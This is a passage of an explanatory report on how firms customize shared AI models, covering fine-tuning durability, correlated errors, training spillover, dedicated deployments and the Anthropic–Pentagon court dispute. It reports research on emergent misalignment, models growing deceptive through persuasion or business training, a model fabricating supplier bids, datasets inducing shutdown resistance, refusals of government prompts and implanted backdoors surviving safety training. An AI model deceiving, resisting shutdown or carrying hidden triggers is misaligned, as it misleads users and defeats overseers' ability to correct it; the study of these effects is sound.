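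Huang and colleagues derive what determines its strength. In the simplest version of their model, the pull on a behavior at a given token is proportional to

(1 − S) · N − S · A

where S is the probability that the model's answer will show the behavior. A measures how concentrated the model's choice of token is in answers that show it, and N does the same for answers that don't. Both are sums of squared probabilities, so an even choice among ten tokens gives 0.1 and an even choice between two gives 0.5. A negative value means the behavior is weakening.

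Suppose a firm has trained its copy to show some behavior 90% of the time, and N is 0.1. If the firm's examples used varied wording and A is 0.1, the pull is −0.08. If the examples all followed a template and A is 0.5, the pull is −0.44, more than five times as strong. In the experiments, safety training on templated answers wore off faster than training on varied ones.

Earlier training can still affect a model after the behavior it taught has worn off. Huang and colleagues compared models that scored about the same on a behavior but had different amounts of earlier training in it, and the models with more earlier training relearned it faster. Two copies can therefore pass the same test but differ in how easily they return to an old behavior.

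These experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale. If it does, a firm's customization is one of the least durable parts of its model. A hospital that trains its copy to write appeals and later trains it to summarize charts should test its appeal writing again. Choosing the new examples carefully may also help. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that examples far from what the model would have written itself do most to trigger the return to earlier behavior.

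### Do copies of one model make the same mistakes?

The more the errors of an insurer's copy and a hospital's copy overlap, the more likely both are to misread the same abbreviation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Having the same architecture raised the figure by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6.

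Models with the same architecture don't necessarily share training, because different developers can train separate models on the same design. The closest comparison to customized copies is one pair of Llama models in a second dataset, where one model is the other with image understanding added. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, compared with an average of 60% for all pairs. But Meta left the language parameters unchanged when it added image understanding, so the pair resembles copies that two firms customize only through prompts. It doesn't show how many shared errors would remain after fine-tuning.

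But models without a common ancestor also share many errors, especially if they are accurate. *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of how well models classify passages from financial documents, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared 27 of the 43 errors that either made, or 63%. Two Qwen models shared 64%. Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous passages. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 that is usual for human forecasters.

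Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why switching to another model family may help so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

In one set of tests on 15 open-weight models, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, the lower correlation reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both models' error rates at the higher correlation would reduce it to 4.2%. The measured rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With a different method of reading the models' judgments, pairs from different families did slightly worse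 than pairs from the same family.

A hospital that wants to catch an insurer's mistakes might therefore gain more from a more accurate model than from an unrelated one. However, models in the same family often differ in size and don't share parameters, while two customized copies start from the same parameters. Copies that differ only in their prompts may share far more of their errors, as the Llama pair did. None of these studies compares two firms' fine-tuned copies, so it is unclear how much training with opposite graders would make their mistakes differ.

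### Are a model's decisive properties fixed?

In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) makes the stronger claim that many "national" AI models are foreign models with some local fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning leaves the decisive properties unchanged: vocabulary, knowledge, cultural alignment, memorized data and license. Câmara declares a conflict of interest because he founded a company that develops its own language models. The company benefits if buyers believe that adapting somebody else's model isn't enough, so each point should rest on the studies behind it.

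Customized copies of a model most clearly inherit its vocabulary. A model reads text through a tokenizer, which splits it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change that list. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap, but by Câmara's count, Amharic still takes 6.8 times as many tokens as English in a commercial tokenizer from 2024. A hospital that pays by the token would pay 6.8 times as much to process a letter in Amharic as in English with that tokenizer, however it customized the model. The license also carries over. Meta, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 to begin the model's name with "Llama".

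Câmara's argument about knowledge relies on Gekhman and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models learn new facts slowly from fine-tuning and hallucinate more as they learn them. This is a good reason not to teach a model a drug formulary by fine-tuning, but a firm can put such facts in the prompt or connect the model to a document store, as Banner did.

On memorized data and other hidden content, he cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues showed that an implanted behavior can survive safety training. They implanted it after pretraining, so the study shows that the effects of earlier training can persist unseen, but not that pretraining is especially hard to override.

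The claim that customized copies inherit traits from shared training is weakest for cultural alignment. Câmara cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues for the view that a model's opinions follow its pretraining data, but the study also found that models trained on human feedback expressed noticeably different opinions from models without that training. Christian and colleagues mostly closed the gap between Llama and Gemma with enough data, and the *Value Drifts* experiments overrode values that supervised fine-tuning had set. Fine-tuning can change inherited values, but only if a firm knows which ones it wants to change and has enough examples that distinguish them from the values it wants instead.

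## Side effects of training on one firm's measure

Training a model on one measure can make other parts of the same answer worse. For example, if an insurer penalizes length, its model may mention other grounds for approval less often. Training can also worsen the model's performance on tasks the firm never scored, such as writing letters to patients, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

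Neither the multitask theory nor the fine-tuning formula covers spillover, which calls for a different response than competing attributes do. When attributes compete, the harm appears in the answers the firm already scores, and protecting one attribute means giving up some of the other. Spillover appears in answers the firm doesn't score, but removing it may not reduce performance on the trained task.

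### Training to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience and then checked whether the models had become less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing a sales pitch from the Amazon description of an electronics product, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They instructed both models to stay truthful. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and picked one of the messages.

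In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two messages about the same item and trains on the one most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. Neither method rewards honesty or penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model.

GPT-4o then searched the test messages for harmful behavior. The table gives the results for text feedback, which won slightly more often on average. A 50% win rate means a tie with the original model.

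| Task | Model | Win rate | Share of messages with harmful behavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7%, 7.2%; populism: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1%, 6.4%; populism: 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7%, 4.8%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6%, 1.9% |
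| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8%, 5.5%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0%, 1.4% |

The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Harmful behavior became more common in nine of the ten pairings of model and behavior. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 29% while the model won more often.

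El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose 6.3 points and misrepresentation rose 5.7%. With text feedback, sales rose 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose 14.0%, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. So a company could probably penalize false claims and keep nearly all of the extra sales. This assumes the judge caught most of the deception, but it may well have missed vaguer exaggerations such as "high-quality materials".

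A real trade-off is more plausible for Qwen's disinformation on social media, where the same calculation gives at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points. But competition can't easily explain the whole increase in disinformation, which nearly tripled from about 17 posts to 49. Picking the better of two messages can at most double the share of a rare kind of message in the training data, even if the audience always prefers it. Either something besides the audience's preference contributed, or the small counts exaggerate the change.

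El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. The models won at least as often on average, but the side effects were less consistent. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, while election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. With this audience, Qwen made real gains in sales, with hardly any more misrepresentation than before training. Across all eight sales runs (two models, two methods, two audiences), the percentage-point changes in win rate and misrepresentation have a correlation of about zero.

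The evidence that competition has an effect is strongest for populist rhetoric, which rose in all eight election runs and was common enough to affect the vote. Whether it is a harm is debatable. El and Zou count it as one because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, though they grant that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

The researchers also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI rejected the election job but had no comparable restriction on sales or social media. So a developer can block some kinds of customer fine-tuning, but a firm that wanted more persuasive sales pitches was free to train for them.

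### Bargaining and business skills

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closest to an independent test. Its experiments have two AI agents bargain when one knows more than the other. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the agent's own payoff made Qwen3-8B a stronger but less honest bargainer, whichever side it played. When both sides trained together, they settled into a one-sided outcome that left less value overall. The training didn't reward deception itself, and it penalized moving away from the original model. This fits the fine-tuning formula, in which such a penalty limits the change but can't prevent it as long as dishonest bargaining earns more.

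Anthropic disclosed in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on dealing with adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed" to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8. The company Andon Labs had the new model run a simulated retail business and found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct. But the model did worse at business, because it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals.

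That looks like a trade-off between profit and honesty, although a model that loses its training in negotiation should negotiate worse however honest it is. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills and keep the model ethical. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in August, Claude Opus 5 set a record in the same kind of simulation, with an average final balance of $11,182, and fabricated supplier bids. High profits and dishonesty still occurred together, but this doesn't show what Opus 5's training rewarded.

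### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a side effect that competition can't explain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, which neither the user nor the assistant mentioned. Afterward the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice that users electrocute themselves and arguments for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

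*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts two controls that narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The insecure code was nearly the same whether or not the user had requested it, so the effect apparently depended on the intent the code implied. A model looks malicious if it slips security holes into a stranger's program, but not if it supplies them for a class.

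Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

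Training with a grader had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in one field, it became misaligned in others, even though a grader supplies only a score, not examples of bad behavior. A firm is unlikely to reward inaccuracy on purpose, but it might use a grader that accepts wrong answers, like the one in Moya and colleagues' experiment. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but did not become broadly misaligned.

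In datasets of fixed size, models became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when three quarters of the code was insecure. A hospital with a few mistakes in its training examples is probably well below a quarter. But a warning sign appeared inside the model when only 5% of the examples were bad, before any test of its answers found a problem.

The effect also varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, left out test questions from the field the model had trained on, and scored each change as

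(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 80% afterward scores 0.5, because it has moved half of the way from 60% to 100%. The average score over all behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the change. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and Qwen's low score may be due to its design, since the LoRA adapters reached fewer parts of that model. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so the exact ranking could change if the training were repeated.

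Deception rose more than any other behavior in nine of the 13 datasets. Most earlier studies reported one overall misalignment rate, often from the eight questions Betley and colleagues used, and that rate can stay low when one behavior gets much worse. Gemma-4-31B's average score was 0.079, but its deception score was 0.425. Models trained on the insecure code dataset gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, on average, but discrimination still increased. A firm that runs one general safety test after fine-tuning could easily miss the behavior that got worse.

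Milder side effects are more common. Reviewing earlier work, Domingues and colleagues note that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the training data is harmless.

### Why the training spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that ten of the 2.1 million features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

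Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining. If a firm then trains it on bad advice, the model can easily fit the examples by strengthening a character who would give such advice, but that character also lies and recommends crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, blocking a small set of persona directions in the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

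Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm (for groups of up to 20 prompts). Prompts that told a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. Writing the same training content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half on average.

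They also tested whether one internal direction accounts for misalignment in general. They had found a direction in a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. This is evidence against a single evil persona behind every case, but there could still be several personas that different kinds of data strengthen.

The two accounts suggest different tests for a customer firm. If Li and colleagues are right, a hospital that trains its copy on appeals should first check similar tasks, such as other letters to insurers. If training has strengthened a persona, the damage could appear in any task. In both accounts, the side effect depends on what the model had already learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activity of the pretrained model, before post-training or the narrow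 fine-tuning, to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. Two firms that train the same reference model on similar data may therefore get similar side effects, even though neither sees the other's copy.

### Ordinary-looking data

Reading its training data may not be enough for a firm to avoid these side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at Transluce and Berkeley used automated search to find small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in some unrelated way. They found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. A model trained on one of these datasets, which consists of everyday questions and answers, responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

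The researchers searched with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five larger or different models they tried (the largest had 14 billion). The most surprising datasets transferred less often, in 53% of cases.

They then showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviors each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several behaviors and any of them counted. GPT-5.6 scored 86%, which suggests a firm could screen its data with an AI model, though much of that score came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. For the one behavior each dataset was designed to produce, GPT-5.6 was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

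Ye and colleagues deliberately looked for harmless-looking datasets with hidden effects, so their collection shows that such data exists but not how often a company would run into it by accident. They do cite Opus 4.7's business training as an accidental case. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappear when the researchers retrain the model. Data that a company chooses for a legitimate purpose can also change the model more broadly than the company intended. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models that pick up a broad ideology from training on one narrow stance. An insurer that trains its copy to take a strict view of one expensive drug might want to check whether the copy has become stricter in general.

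### Repairing what the developer neglected

Spillover can also work in a firm's favor. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code, and retrained it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, with about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the unrelated test questions were misaligned. Retraining it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, lowered the rate to 0.5%. A repair in one field carried over to others, but not completely. Some bad behaviors on a broader test had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

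This repair was probably easy because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to behave well before it learned to misbehave. Huang and colleagues found that models soon lose recently learned misbehavior during harmless training, so the 120 examples may mainly have let the model return to its earlier habits. It is harder for a hospital to train a model to state its confidence accurately in a rare specialty that the developer never trained for, because the model has no earlier good behavior to return to and its tendency to return to old habits works against the new training.

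Within the trained task, a firm can add the neglected attribute to its grader. The insurer's model, for example, mentions another ground for approval in 10% of its right answers, with β at 0.25. By the fine-tuning formula, a bonus of a quarter of a point for the mention would raise that share to 23%, and a full point would raise it to 86%. If the insurer also deducts a quarter of a point for the added length, the smaller bonus only cancels the deduction and the share stays at 10%. Neither bonus guarantees that the model will mention other grounds in tasks the grader never scores.

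Opus 4.7 may be an example of a repair that did carry over to other situations. Its training against adversarial agents, which was part of its business training, may also have helped it resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. In one comparison, such attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 0.26% against Opus 4.8, which didn't have that training. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the release, attributes the difference to the missing training. This is a guess, since the two models differed in other ways, but if it's right, the same training made Opus 4.7 both harder to fool and less honest.

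Preventing harmful spillover is hard. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules but found no good way to reduce misalignment while fitting the narrow examples equally well. A penalty for moving away from the reference model reduces emergent misalignment but also hurts performance, according to work by Kaczér and colleagues that El and Zou cite.

Some firms want to undo something the developer did on purpose. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to remove political censorship. A convincing test of such retraining would use topics and languages missing from the training examples. It should also vary the context, because retraining can hide a fault without removing it. Domingues and colleagues describe models that passed the standard tests after treatment for emergent misalignment but still misbehaved when the context contained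 certain triggers.

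## Dedicated deployments and who controls them

A firm can also pay for its own deployment of a model without changing the model's training. "Dedicated deployment" covers several arrangements, some of which change only where the model runs.

| What the customer reserves | What it gains | Does the model behave differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Speed that other customers' traffic can't affect | No |
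| Data isolation | Prompts and records that outsiders can't read | No |
| A frozen version | The same parameters for as long as the arrangement lasts | No, and it won't change later either |
| Special behavior | A version the developer trained for this customer or group | Yes, in the ways the developer agreed to |
| The parameters themselves, also called weights | The ability to run, inspect and retrain the model | Only if the customer retrains it |

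Reserved capacity and isolated data do not change the model's incentives. The same parameters give the same next-token probabilities on any machine, and keeping records private does not add to any training score.

If isolation keeps the developer from seeing a customer's conversations, the developer can't step in when somebody misuses the model or learn from the model's mistakes. An isolated customer probably has less influence on the next version unless the customer reports problems itself.

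A frozen version protects a customer from changes it didn't ask for, such as OpenAI's new defaults, but it also keeps every old fault. Only the arrangements in the last two rows can give a firm a model with different incentives, and special behavior still depends on what the developer is willing to train.

### A version for government customers

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security agencies. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models refuse less often when working with classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in relevant languages and dialects, and interpret cybersecurity data better. It gives no figures for these changes. Anthropic based the models on feedback from government customers and put them through the same safety testing as its other models. They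 can run in top-secret settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

Few other customers want a model that refuses less when it handles classified documents, so economic theory recommends that a customer who does want one have its own agent. But Claude Gov serves more than one agency. In August 2025 Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced an agreement to supply it to all three branches of government. An intelligence agency and a court that both use it share an agent, unless someone settles their differences before they go to Anthropic.

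A much fuller account of Claude Gov exists because Anthropic sued the government in 2026. The table draws on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
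| Uses the contract allows | Fewer | Analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
| Uses the contract forbids | More | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

The version of a model affects which tasks a customer can use it for. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to let the CDC use the model for its work.

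Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the model doesn't change by itself. Only Anthropic can make a new version, which requires training a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it.

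### The two uses Anthropic excluded

The Pentagon had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In fall 2025 it told the company that a new deployment would require permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

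Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it didn't accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

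Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on March 3.

Both of the disputed restrictions were promises by the customer. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov and couldn't see whether the Pentagon kept them. They limited the principal, not the agent, so a contract that allowed all lawful uses would not have changed the model's parameters. A model can also refuse a task that its contract allows if the developer trained it to refuse.

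The government's lawyers similarly wrote that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it, whatever its contract said. The California court took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

Hegseth's order to contractors doesn't fit the economic models of common agency, because one principal tried to decide whether others could deal with the agent at all. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon's own agreement was worth. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. The government later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order. But a customer with such influence over other customers can put far more pressure on a developer than it could by withdrawing only its own spending.

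### How much control the developer keeps

The government's risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's executives explained under oath why the company couldn't do this. The government offered no evidence to rebut their testimony and dropped the claim.

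Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

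Another of Michael's points is harder to dismiss. He declared that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. If he remembers this correctly, a commander might have needed Anthropic's permission during an operation. Claude would have run whether or not the commander asked, but going ahead without asking would have broken the Pentagon's contract.

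Thayer (2026) makes the government's general case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces real uncertainty when the vendor of a critical AI system reserves control over its lawful uses. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, supports the government's position, and he filed a brief on the government's side in the appeal.

The remaining technical argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. This is possible in principle. Hubinger and colleagues implanted a hidden behavior that survived safety training, and a customer who tests a model on the situations it expects could miss a trigger it didn't anticipate. But the government presented no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the Pentagon would face the same problem with any other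 closed model it bought instead.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and a different court reviewed each designation.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
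| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The court set it aside | It remains in force |

The California court read section 3252 as covering covert acts, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. It also doubted that the government feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". By April, the White House was discussing how the government might work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The court added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but could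 not punish Anthropic for criticizing it or impose the ban without first giving the company notice and a chance to respond.

The appeals court had favored the government from early on. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage military AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a separate problem from the vendor's control, since a customer who owned the weights would still face it.

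In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas, joined by Rao, pointed out in the majority opinion that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The CDC's refused prompts may be one of those occasions, though they involved the commercial model. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so it did not require a bad motive.

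Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The two courts hardly disagree about the facts. The California court emphasized that Anthropic can't change the copy already running, while the majority emphasized that Anthropic decides how the next one will behave.

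The amber remark also applies to ordinary customers. A hospital may have full control of a frozen copy, but models improve quickly, and the hospital will probably want a better one within a year or two. The new model will have whatever habits the developer has since trained into it. The economic models don't include this problem because the agent in them acts only once and never needs replacing.

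A common objection to the majority's reading is that it covers too much, since every major developer trains some limits into its models. OpenAI's root-level rules, for instance, seem to fit the same definition. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued similarly in her dissent. She inferred from the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", that Congress meant deceptive acts, not restrictions a contractor enforces openly. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

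The law also requires an agency head to find that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But these requirements didn't constrain Hegseth much, because the majority let him make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude, which would have taken time and money.

The courts also disagreed about why he acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the majority notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. The California court observed that Anthropic's restrictions were just as old and had caused no trouble either. The timing can't settle the matter, because Amodei's statement of February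 26 was both the final refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo favors the California court's view. He wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For that reason, Morse expected on November 20 that it would agree to rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

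### Losing access to a model

The government can also take a model away from customers who have no dispute with the developer. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes the episode. A firm that runs a model on a private server still has no say in such an order, so the arrangement resembles intrinsic common agency.

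More often, customers lose a model because its developer retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. The original GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months.

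A firm loses its fine-tuned model when the provider shuts down the base model. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and customers' fine-tuned versions of it for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement. A hospital that had trained o4-mini with its own grader would lose that training.

OpenAI says that customers may "in some cases" be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, and tells them to ask its sales team. Reserving computers doesn't change how the model behaves, but it can let a firm keep a frozen version. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the offer includes fine-tuned copies, so a firm that depends on one would need to settle that in its contract before the model is retired.

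## What it costs a firm to have and keep its own model

Somebody has to build a general model before a firm can adapt it. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) worked out how much a developer and its customers each invest when they share the revenue from an adapted model. Their theory helps explain who pays for the layers all copies share. It doesn't cover what happens when the developer stops offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing, or when a firm retrains an open-weight model.

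### How a developer and a customer divide the work

The game has two players, a developer and a specialist (a firm that adapts the model to one field). First they agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue. Then the developer pays to bring the model to a general level of performance, g. Finally the specialist pays to raise its performance in that field to f. Their profits are

developer: δ·r(f) − cost of reaching g

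specialist: (1 − δ)·r(f) − cost of getting from g to f

where r(f) is the revenue at the final level. If they can't agree on a share, both get nothing.

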